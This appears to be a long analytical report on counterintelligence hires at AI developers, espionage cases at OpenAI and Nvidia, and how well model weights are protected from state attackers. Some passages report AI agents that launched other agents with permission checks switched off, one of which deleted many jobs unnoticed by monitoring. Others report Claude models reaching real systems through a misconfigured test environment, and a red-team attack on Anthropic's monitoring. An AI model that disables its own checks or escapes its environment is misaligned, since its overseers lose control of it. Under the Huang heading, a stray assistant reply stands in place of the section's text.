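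Prosecutors also said the Saudi consulate had offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund his release. They alleged that a Saudi military official paid for the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The details of the trip are unclear. In Bot Mutiny's account, the government bought the tickets a few days after the arrest, but lawyers for both sides said his wife had already left.

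Most of this has an innocent explanation. Gulf states openly recruit AI engineers, someone can agree that their country needs engineers without agreeing to bug a room, and consulates help citizens who are arrested abroad. The messages would matter much more if one of them mentioned OpenAI's meetings, but prosecutors have not publicly described any that does. The job offer could even suggest the business motive, since someone about to join a new AI project might want to bring useful knowledge.

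On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held because he might flee, but the judge allowed his release on November 24. Between those dates, the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that he wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

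Tse set a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

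The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that the engineer had spied for the Saudi government. A bail ruling settles little about guilt, and it doesn't affect the evidence about the recorder. But the case for a foreign intelligence operation was no stronger in late November than in October, and by some measures it was weaker. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reported that his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment, which is good advice on the question of Saudi involvement.

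### Jensen Huang's resignation

I can't verify the events this section describes, so I haven't written them up as fact. If they come from a fictional scenario, the report should say so in the section title and the paragraph. If they come from news reporting, could you share the source so I can attribute each claim to it?

China denies any espionage. Ma does not report a response from Alice Huang. The allegation rests on officials' accounts of surveillance that outsiders can't examine.

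Nvidia's board opened an investigation. On November 11, *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026) reported that the board was still looking into whether the affair had compromised secrets. Four days later, *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) quoted the board as saying it had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised". That statement reflects only what the board knew at the time. Directors have an obvious interest in calming customers and shareholders, and they can check emails and file transfers much more easily than private conversations.

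The board and the officials could both be right. Someone close to Jensen Huang might have told Beijing about his mood, his travel or his talks with Donald Trump about chip exports, which are not necessarily Nvidia secrets. She might also have passed on information from Megaspeed. But the board may not have seen the surveillance evidence, and without it the board could not say whether the officials were wrong.

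### Who can overrule the boss

OpenAI could put Alfozan on leave, take his laptop and search his bag. A security officer at Nvidia would have been unlikely to do any of this to Jensen Huang, who could have dismissed the officer.

Nvidia spent nearly $4 million protecting its chief executive in fiscal 2026, by Fortune's count, and had been hiring counterintelligence staff all year. Bodyguards keep away people an executive does not want to see, but a companion he has chosen is a different kind of risk. His guards may well know about the relationship long before the board does and have no one they can safely tell.

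Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative, told Fortune that a warning from security staff can come too late, when the executive is already attached to the other person and does not want to hear it. He recommends teaching executives to recognize manipulation and giving other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. Training has to come first because it works best before the executive has a particular person to defend. Once the relationship has started, the way to intervene matters more.

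O'Neill's argument explains how a warning could fail, but there is no public evidence that anyone in Nvidia's security department gave one. Its staff may not have known, or they may have known and kept quiet.

To handle the same problem, the government requires federal employees with security clearances, whatever their rank, to report close or intimate relationships with foreign nationals. The agency can suspend an employee's access to secrets while it investigates. An AI company could write a similar rule into its chief executive's contract, but only the board is in a position to enforce it. The board would need to let the head of security take concerns about the chief executive directly to an independent director, without asking the chief executive or anyone who reports to him, and protect the head of security's job afterwards.

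A veteran on the board, such as Paul Nakasone at OpenAI, could tell the other directors how a foreign service cultivates a target and vote on what to do, which a veteran in the security department can't. The conversation would still be awkward, because directors would have to confront a successful founder about his private life on the basis of a suspicion. A false alarm could drive out the chief executive or lead the other person to sue. Jensen Huang had led Nvidia since 1993, and most of its shareholders would have been reluctant to lose him over a rumor.

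The usual security advice is sensible, but it also depends on the executive's cooperation. Michael Evanoff, the former State Department security chief, told Tuddenham that executives should vary their routines, get a counterintelligence briefing before traveling abroad, and, in countries known for corporate espionage, carry borrowed laptops and phones with nothing confidential on them.

Evanoff also warned about fake video calls, which he said people identify correctly only about half the time in controlled tests. This is another reason to let employees question the chief executive, because staff who always obey the chief executive will also obey an impostor.

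### What the government offers

FBI field offices have staff who brief local companies on foreign spying and take reports from them. The FBI can also give a "defensive briefing", in which agents tell a person that a foreign service seems to be targeting them. Around 2015, it gave one to Eric Swalwell, then a California congressman, about a suspected Chinese operative who had helped raise money for him. According to Axios, he cut off contact. The FBI could not have forced him to do so, and the briefing worked because he believed it.

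Military investigators also advise firms that sell to the Pentagon. Companies with a facility clearance, such as Anthropic, have to report suspicious contacts to the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency.

DiMolfetta reported executives' complaint that this help is one-sided, and it is easy to see why they feel that way. A cleared company must tell the government what it notices, but the government has no duty to share what it knows in return. Officials have reason to hold back, since a warning could reveal that they are intercepting someone's messages, spoil a prosecution or ruin an innocent person's career. Companies therefore tend to get general briefings about methods, although they would prefer to know whom to suspect.

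The exchange is still harder when the suspicion is about a chief executive, because officials would normally bring a serious warning to the company's leader. According to Ma, US intelligence agencies had raised alarms about Jensen Huang's relationship, yet he kept his access to Trump and top officials. It is unclear whether the agencies warned anyone at Nvidia. If they did not, hiring more counterintelligence staff would have made little difference, because the most important facts were in government files.

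Someone who spent twenty years at the FBI knows which squad handles Chinese or Saudi cases and what an agent needs to hear before opening one. Agents may also speak more frankly to a person they have worked with, and a veteran can better interpret a vague warning. If an agent says only that the company should review its visitor policy for a certain building, a former colleague might understand that the agent is concerned about a particular visitor.

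An agent still can't legally give classified information to a friend, and even a veteran who is cleared to receive it may be forbidden to repeat it to the chief executive. The agent could commit a crime just by hinting at more than they are allowed to disclose. Senior officials who left government recently would probably break the one-year ban on seeking official action if they asked their old department to open an investigation for a new employer.

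The OpenAI case comes closest to testing whether veterans make cooperation with law enforcement easier. In 2023 the company did not tell the police about the intrusion into its internal forum. In 2026, with an FBI veteran running corporate security, it called the bureau, and the arrest followed nine days after the microphone was discovered. The change fits that idea, but it also has simpler explanations. Planting a hidden microphone is plainly a crime, and there was a suspect in the building. FBI Director Kash Patel also calls protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, so agents would probably have responded whoever called.

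The information in that case also went from the company to the government, the direction executives already complain about. There is no public example of an AI developer catching a spy because a former colleague of its security chief warned the company, though neither side would have much reason to publicize one.

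## Whether the hires have made AI models harder to steal

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A developer at level 3 can probably protect its model weights from criminal gangs, but not from a leading state's hackers. Two and a half years after Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, neither company had reached the levels where experience of government spying should help most.

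The Israeli news site ynet explained that a thief with a model's weights could run it without some of the safeguards its developer puts around it. The thief would not need an account, so the developer could not cut off access by closing one.

### The rating and Anthropic's objection

Two former officials agreed with the reviews. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also saw a mismatch between the dangers the companies describe and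 what they spend on security.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint, but it means the rating could be too high as well as too low. An outside reviewer might miss a control that the company keeps secret, which would make the rating too low, or a fault that only employees know about, which would make it too high.

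The objection also matters more for the difference between "just below 3" and "3" than for the gap to level 4, because Anthropic had already acknowledged most of that gap. Its second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on model weight security. Anthropic applies its own standard, ASL-3, which is not the same as RAND's level 3. A post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, are "out of scope", in the wording Faisal quotes. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of protecting against them, and that it is investing heavily to do so. Its statement is much better evidence about its own systems than about its competitors'.

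In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is grateful for Anthropic's candor but unhappy with what it disclosed. He points out that Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than anything it had released by then, and that losing it would be extremely bad. Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry than it meets itself. Under that standard, stolen weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

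OpenAI concedes in a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in also "compromised parts of our internal research infrastructure". The paper is about AI agents rather than spies, but a barrier that fails against an agent may well fail against a skilled person using one.

In a separate intrusion in July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its model weights, but a state agency has far more money and patience than a three-person team.

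### Why the rating doesn't settle the question

These findings all describe how secure the companies are now. Determining what the veterans contributed would require knowing how secure the companies would have been without them.

No earlier rating made on the same basis exists for comparison. RAND published its scale only in 2024, and Anthropic's risk reports are the company's own assessments. If OpenAI was at level 2 in early 2023, when a hacker got into its staff forum, level 3 would be progress, and the former FBI agents who arrived that year might deserve some credit. If it was already near level 3, the hires changed little that the scale can measure.

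Reaching a higher level also gets harder over time, because RAND defines each level by the attackers a developer can stop, and attackers are improving. A company could therefore strengthen its security every year and still stay at level 3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons to expect the risk of theft to grow. The company keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies. AI is improving faster than defenses are. And as developers close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as training a copy on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

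Many of the veterans have also had little time to change anything. At both companies, more than half of the counterintelligence hires in the Revelio count arrived in 2026. Some may have started after the reviewers finished.

There is also no good comparison company, because no developer has similar models and faces similar attackers but employs no former security officials. Google and Meta differ from OpenAI in so many other ways, including their decades of experience defending large networks, that a difference in their ratings would be weak evidence of the hires' effect.

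Successful prevention is also invisible, so a few years without a theft are only weak evidence that the hires helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer without such hires has a 20 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in any year, and that the hires cut this to 10 percent. Although that would be a large improvement, the chance of getting through two years without a theft would rise only from 64 percent to 81 percent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the hires had this effect or none should, after two years without a theft, raise the probability that they had it from 50 percent to only about 56 percent.

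Even that assumes somebody would notice a theft. In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and the CIA found out only when WikiLeaks started publishing them in March 2017. An internal task force later concluded that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state that kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. It also found that the CIA had not compartmentalized its most sensitive cyber weapons, that users shared administrator passwords, and that the people responsible had prioritized building weapons over securing them. Critics now see the same mistakes at AI developers, and the CIA made them even though its staff had excellent training in espionage.

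Anthropic could answer part of its own objection by giving RAND access and repeating the exercise each year. It allowed something similar in February and March 2026, when a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use. The researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

### What happened in other industries

There are enough banks, retailers and hospitals to compare. Researchers have studied whether those with more technical expertise among their leaders suffer fewer breaches, but the results are less helpful than hoped.

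*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and colleagues, 2016) examines breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. But relatively new committees accounted for this pattern, and as a committee became more established, its company became less likely to suffer a breach.

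*The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) had a more encouraging result for managers. Companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to have a reported breach. An executive who works on security every day might do more good than a committee that meets a few times a year, but the two studies used different data, so comparing them can't show whether that is true.

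The study closest to Nakasone's role on OpenAI's board is *Cybersecurity, Audit, and the Board* (2024), by the Diligent Institute and the ratings firm Bitsight, which covered more than 4,000 companies. Companies with a cybersecurity expert on the audit committee or a specialized risk committee had better security ratings than those whose expert sat on the board but on neither committee. OpenAI put Nakasone on its Safety and Security Committee, the kind of arrangement associated with better ratings. However, both organizations sell services to companies worried about cybersecurity, and Bitsight rates companies from the outside, which Anthropic complained about in RAND's case.

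All three studies have trouble separating cause from effect, because companies hire experts after something goes wrong. Home Depot lost the details of tens of millions of payment cards in 2014 and hired Jamil Farshchi as its security chief the next year. Equifax lost the personal data of more than 140 million Americans in 2017 and hired him the year after that. A researcher who only counted breaches and experts would link Farshchi to both breaches, even though he arrived after them. The software company SolarWinds brought in Chris Krebs, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, in January 2021, weeks after it became public that Russian hackers had used the company to reach its customers.

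*The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (Banker and Feng, 2019) found that a breach caused by a fault in a company's systems made its chief information officer 72 percent more likely to leave. The expert in the job after a breach is therefore often a replacement.

The data are also biased in a way that could make good security staff look bad. They include only detected breaches, and a company with skilled investigators finds intrusions that another company would miss.

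The effect of the hires would be easier to measure if a rule or an accident had given some companies security experts for reasons unrelated to the companies' security. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making listed companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, which would at least have produced better records, but it dropped the requirement from the final rule in 2023.

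Even without flaws, these studies would be an uncertain guide to AI developers. They measure expertise in technology and do not separate former intelligence officers from anyone else. Most of the breaches they count are thefts of customer data, often by criminals, because companies have to report those. Such thefts differ from an attack by a foreign agency that wants one particular file and is willing to wait years for it.

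### Five ways to steal from an AI developer

Without good statistics, the best remaining approach is to ask what a veteran could do about each kind of attack.

| Route | What a security veteran adds | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted applicant | Skill at interviewing and at testing a life story | Money for vetting; slower hiring |
| Employee under pressure from a foreign state | Early recognition of an approach; handling that makes people willing to report it | Technical limits on what one person can copy; practical help for the employee |
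| Hidden microphone or camera | Experience of searching rooms and of choosing which to search | Equipment, locks and frequent checks |
| Remote break-in through unknown software flaws | Knowledge of how state hackers plan; realistic tests | Many engineers, rebuilt systems and some slower research |
| Tampered or careless supplier | A sense of which suppliers a state would choose | Fewer suppliers, stricter contracts and checks on what they deliver |

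A former security official can do much to stop crude impostors, such as the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic has reported. A spy who is a real engineer with a real career is harder to catch. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph and became one of the agency's leading Cuba analysts before the FBI arrested her in 2001. Private companies have weaker tools than the agency had. For instance, federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants polygraphs.

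The hires' experience probably matters most when someone is pressuring an employee. For example, an employee's brother might lose his job in another country, and the employee might then get a friendly message about how to fix it. A former case officer or counterintelligence agent knows how these approaches develop and can explain them to staff beforehand. But the employee also needs to believe that telling the company will not end their own career. The hires' experience stops being an advantage if employees see the security department mainly as the people who ask to look at their phones.

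A company also has to plan for employees who don't report being approached by a spy. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the model weights, so a spy has to recruit or deceive a second person. This requirement resembles the military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but banks use the same approach, and an engineer could have suggested it instead of a former official.

Even an investigator with twenty years at the FBI also needs records to work from. Anthropic disclosed that one employee, whose use of AI it was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, that agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The agents were discovered because of the deletions, not through monitoring. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but can't confirm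 it, because there is no record to check. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on such clusters.

The best evidence of success in preventing theft concerns hidden devices, since OpenAI's search team found the recorder in its meeting room within about two days. Searching rooms protects more than it did when the main secrets were enormous files, because some secrets are now short enough to say aloud. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. The central idea of a mathematical attack might fit on a whiteboard, and two people could discuss it in ten minutes.

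A remote break-in is the hardest of the five to stop by hiring veterans. The attacks that Anthropic puts out of scope use "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A state team might use one flaw to get onto an employee's laptop, another to become an administrator and a third to reach the machines that hold the weights. A former NSA hacker can say which of these steps would be hardest for the attackers and run a convincing rehearsal of the attack, but somebody still has to rebuild the systems afterwards.

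Anthropic's list of ten controls on its weights gives examples of that work. The controls include hardware security keys, blocking all programs except approved ones, separate network zones, hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts, and limits on how fast data can leave. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten and does not reveal which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

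The limit on outgoing traffic draws little on intelligence experience. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 50 megabits per second, the same theft takes almost four days, which gives defenders time to notice. The cap can slow a theft even if they don't recognize the thief or know which flaw the thief used. But engineers have to find every route out of the network, and researchers have to accept slower transfers.

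Suppliers have caused some of the most embarrassing recent failures. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This access had been open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic closed it the same day. The key let the contractors use the models but not copy them, and nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which Claude models got onto the internet and reached real computer systems because another company had misconfigured a test environment it ran.

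In October 2026, outside testers, probably from Cathedral, broke into Slack, the messaging service that Anthropic's staff use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest of that autumn's hacks and noted that OpenAI also relies mainly on Slack. A former security official might have warned that a spy would try to get in through a supplier first, but Anthropic cannot rewrite Slack, and replacing it would be a large engineering project.

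The SolarWinds attack is a reason not to expect too much from government experience, because people who understand how such attacks succeed may still have no way to stop the next one. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update, which up to 18,000 customers installed, including several US government departments. Nakasone was running the NSA and Cyber Command at the time. FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, discovered the attack that December. In fairness to Nakasone, the law restricts what the NSA may do on domestic networks, and the attackers deliberately operated from servers inside the United States.

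### How much research to give up

The measures Rosen says the companies need have little to do with catching spies. Mehta says the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten their control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information, and that these steps could slow model development.

OpenAI already isolates some of its work, using offline computers and tented projects. Extending that isolation to the systems researchers use all day would be a bigger burden. A team on an isolated cluster needs its own copy of any AI model it works with, which gives the company another set of weights to guard. If isolation made research 10 percent slower, a developer would lose about five weeks a year, long enough for a competitor to release a better model.

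Sam Altman can order slower, more isolated research at OpenAI, and the board can press him to, but Aristedes Mahairas, who runs corporate security, can't. Nakasone's seat on the Safety and Security Committee could therefore matter more than all the investigators' work, because the committee has formal power over security decisions as well as releases. There is no public sign that it has used that power to order such a change.

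The executives also have a reason to choose too little security even if they fully understand the threat. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals or power grids, much of the damage falls on people who never did business with the developer, while the developer alone bears the five lost weeks. A former official can make executives more aware of the danger but can't change that incentive.

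Rosen also wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialized help. Former officials with active clearances could receive a warning about a supplier, but the engineers who have to replace its software might not be cleared to hear the reason.

Neuberger proposes making the companies do more, and OpenAI now asks for something similar. In its policy paper, OpenAI calls on governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. A common rule would make isolation less of a competitive disadvantage for each company, because its American competitors would have to slow down as well, but it would not slow competitors in countries without the rule.

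## Whether the hires show alignment with the government

The claim that these hires show alignment with the government needs its own evidence. Weak evidence that security veterans protect AI models is not evidence that companies hired them to please the government, because a company can recruit counterintelligence officers in good faith and still have poor security. The claim can mean at least four things, and the relevant evidence depends on which one is meant.

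| Meaning of government alignment | Earlier case that bears on it | Better evidence than a hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants government contracts | OpenAI gave Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, a job that includes explaining military needs to its teams | Bids, prices and the size of the sales staff |
| The company wants political protection | OpenAI and Anthropic have hired 36 of Joe Biden's former officials between them, some of whom may return to power | Lobbying, donations and requests for favorable rules |
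| The company's decisions follow official wishes | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours | Decisions that officials asked for and that cost the company money or users |
| The company gives agencies access to data | Edward Snowden expected this when Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, but no evidence of it has appeared | Internal documents or testimony from engineers |

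A company can fit one row and not another. Anthropic spent 18 months getting a clearance for classified work, then put that work at risk over two prohibitions. A developer that wants no involvement with the military may still have to hand over users' messages when the law requires it.

A company's other actions are sometimes better evidence than its hires. Around the end of 2024, Anduril and Palantir were forming a group to bid jointly for military contracts, and press reports named OpenAI as a likely member, according to Responsible Statecraft. Joining would be a fairly clear sign that OpenAI wanted contracts. As for political protection, Revolving Door Project reports that Anthropic's outside lobbyists include Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Donald Trump. In May 2026 Anthropic also gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, while attorneys general from both parties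 were moving against AI companies over users' safety. Anthropic also has 14 former Biden officials on its staff, so it seems to want allies in both parties.

Other companies behave similarly when they face political risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments* (2025) summarizes research that measured each company's political risk from transcripts of its earnings calls. When that risk rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large change, the company became 7.7 percent more likely to appoint a politically connected director. If that is a relative increase, a 10 percent chance would become about 10.8 percent, so political risk explains only a small part of who gets a board seat.

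Non-political risk did not lead companies to appoint more politically connected directors. That is slight evidence against the view that OpenAI appointed Nakasone because it feared theft, but he commanded professional hackers, while most politically connected directors know nothing about hacking.

### How much a hire can prove

A hire is evidence of alignment with the government only if aligned AI developers make such hires more often than unaligned ones do. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 percent of aligned developers would hire a former intelligence officer, and that 70 percent of unaligned ones would too, because they also worry about spies. Out of 100 developers of each type, 160 would make the hire, and 90 of those, or about 56 percent, would be aligned. Someone who started with a 50 percent probability that a developer was aligned would therefore raise it by only about six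 points after learning of the hire.

With the same numbers, not hiring a former intelligence officer would be more informative. Only ten aligned and 30 unaligned developers would hire none, so the probability of alignment would fall from 50 to 25 percent.

A long list of hires is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the hires are not independent. A company that decides to sell to the Pentagon needs a policy expert, a sales lead and someone to build secure rooms, so one decision leads to all three hires. Ten independent hires, each as informative as the one in the example, would raise the probability from 50 to about 92 percent, but ten related hires would raise it less. The 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI therefore amount to far fewer than 22 separate pieces of evidence.

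The kind of job matters more than the number of people hired. The percentages in this table are also invented, and they concern only whether a developer wants government contracts.

| Hire | Developers wanting contracts that would make it | Other developers that would make it | A 50% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of sales to the Pentagon | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Retired general on the board | 40% | 25% | 62% |
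| Investigator of leaks and spying | 90% | 80% | 53% |

Anthropic's advertisement for a head of Pentagon sales is better evidence that it wants Pentagon contracts than its 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026 are. A company with no interest in selling to the Pentagon would have almost no use for that role, but it may well need an investigator. The advertisement is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic shares users' data with intelligence agencies, since the company would need the salesperson either way.

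### Former officials at defense contractors

Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers, but data from the defense industry gives some idea of which companies hire former officials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel files with tax records and contractors' data. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 senior officials and acquisition staff in 2019 who had recently left the Pentagon. Acquisition staff, who plan and manage purchases, made up 94 percent of the group, and only 75 people were generals or admirals.

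Most of these former officials worked for weapons makers. Raytheon employed 315, while five companies that mainly sell off-the-shelf goods and services employed at most 88 between them. Sales alone don't explain the difference. The Pentagon committed about $3.1 billion each to BAE Systems and Atlantic Diving Supply that year, but BAE, which makes weapons, employed 108 of the former officials, while Atlantic Diving Supply, which doesn't, employed ten or fewer.

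A company can sell the Pentagon billions of dollars' worth of ordinary goods while employing hardly any former officials. Weapons makers probably need more of them because they spend years working out with the military what a product should do. AI developers are somewhere in between, because a ChatGPT subscription is an off-the-shelf product, but a model for classified networks requires clearances, secure rooms and long negotiations about permitted uses. A developer that wants classified work has practical reasons to hire former officials even if it never asks them for a favor.

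Counts of such people tend to be too low. Ten contractors told GAO they employed 816 of these former officials, but GAO's own analysis found 1,149 at the same companies. If employers miss more than a quarter of them, researchers who count former officials at AI developers from public career profiles probably miss many too. GAO had earlier found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 of them in 2006, about 65 percent at seven companies.

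### Whether connected people bring contracts

*Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) examined 270,143 contracts awarded by 27 countries between 2009 and 2017. Defense contracts were 39.6 percent larger when the winning company had a former member of the buying country's military among its managers or directors. The difference was 87.6 percent for high-ranking officers and 26.2 percent for lower ranks. Contracts outside defense showed no such difference, so better-run companies hiring former officers is probably not the whole explanation.

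To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked at companies that lost a former government employee to death or to retirement after age 65. These companies became less likely to win a contract. This is a good test because companies seldom choose the timing of such losses, but it cannot separate influence from skill. The company loses both the person's contacts in the ministry and their knowledge of how to write a good bid.

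The sample does not include the United States. The effect was much smaller where governments were more effective. In one comparison, having any former employee of the buying government was associated with contracts 63.4 percent larger, but only 9.2 percent larger when government effectiveness was one standard deviation higher.

*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examined the 1994 election, in which Republicans won control of both houses of Congress. It found that companies whose boards had ties to Republicans then gained a large amount of government business, while companies tied to Democrats lost business. If connections work this way, Anthropic's council, with its even mix of Republicans and Democrats, is a sensible hedge against either party losing power.

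*The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) examines the sudden rise in American defense spending after the September 11 attacks. Companies that lobbied received contracts about a third larger than companies that did not, and companies with connected boards had a similar advantage. The increase appeared mainly among companies with limited ability to support the Pentagon's efforts efficiently, and in contracts that received less scrutiny, which looks more like favoritism than merit. But the data do not establish cause and effect, and the paper's 2022 version acknowledges that connected companies may have benefited from better information.

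Investors also seem to value these hires. Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, traced the careers of 383 people who had held Senate-confirmed Pentagon posts under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama. When a listed company announced that it was hiring one of them, its shares rose an average of 0.79 percent more than expected on the day and 1.05 percent over two days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is roughly $80 million to $105 million. The estimate is statistically weaker than their result for people moving into government. Share prices also show only what investors expect. Nobody can apply this test to Anthropic's advisory council, because the company's shares began trading more than a year after the council launched.

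Ağca and Igan's result may be the most relevant to AI developers, since the Pentagon is now buying AI in a hurry. It reached its February 2026 agreement with OpenAI in only a few days. But a connected director matters less when there are few competitors, and only a handful of companies have models good enough to replace Claude on a classified network, compared with the thousands that can supply boots or fuel. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible, needed a replacement, he called Sam Altman.

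None of this research measures whether a company gives intelligence agencies its data. Cumming and colleagues provide a small hint about whether companies follow officials' wishes. They found that in richer countries, contracts linked to political connections were associated with lower company value, by about 1.6 percent for a one-standard-deviation increase. They suggest officials may exploit the companies they are close to, for instance by getting them to do things that make political sense but lose money. But they observed no such requests, and managers wasting money to win contracts could produce the same result.

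### From technology companies into government

People also move from technology companies into government, sometimes without leaving their jobs. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced a reserve unit in which Kevin Weil of OpenAI and three other technology executives became lieutenant colonels. Members must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

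Three more executives joined Detachment 201 in June 2026. Driscoll, then Army secretary, swore them in less than five months before OpenAI announced his new job, though none of the three came from OpenAI. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the first four had helped the Army place software developers in operational units, find ways to produce munitions faster and adapt self-driving technology to aerial and maritime robots.

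An officer could favor his own company. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, reportedly holds stock and options worth more than $200 million, and Palantir has won an $823 million Army contract. The Army says members must disclose their finances and stay out of matters in which they have a financial interest, lawyers review each task, and members may not take part in choosing suppliers. It kept Sankar away from AI programs and had him advise on managing talent.

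These rules do less to limit advice given before there is a purchase. An executive who helps the Army decide what kind of counter-drone system it needs influences the market and brings knowledge of the Army's needs back to their company. The first group's work touched on counter-drone technology, a field in which OpenAI has worked with Anduril since December 2024. But the Army has not fully disclosed who advised on what, so there is no basis for linking Weil to that work. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) lists him as OpenAI's former chief product officer, so the company's influence through him may have shrunk.

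A full-time government post would give a technology executive more power. On November 9, 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defense. LoSapio joined Palantir in 2017 and seems to have taken over its top security job when Dane Stuckey left for OpenAI.

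Matishak and Smalley (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*, report that CISA has lost more than 1,000 people, a third of its staff, during Trump's second term. The agency could use someone who has defended a company that foreign intelligence services want to break into. But it is part of the Department of Homeland Security, a large Palantir customer. Senator Gary Peters said the nominee, LoSapio, must show that he would put the national interest above political pressure. Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, said protecting a company that builds AI is very different from running CISA.

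The nomination may not lead to anything. If the Senate adjourns without a vote, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again and face a Democratic majority. A former official also pointed out that the nomination came just when the acting director needed one to stay in his post. The nomination is weak evidence about AI developers in any case, because Palantir mainly builds software around other companies' models.

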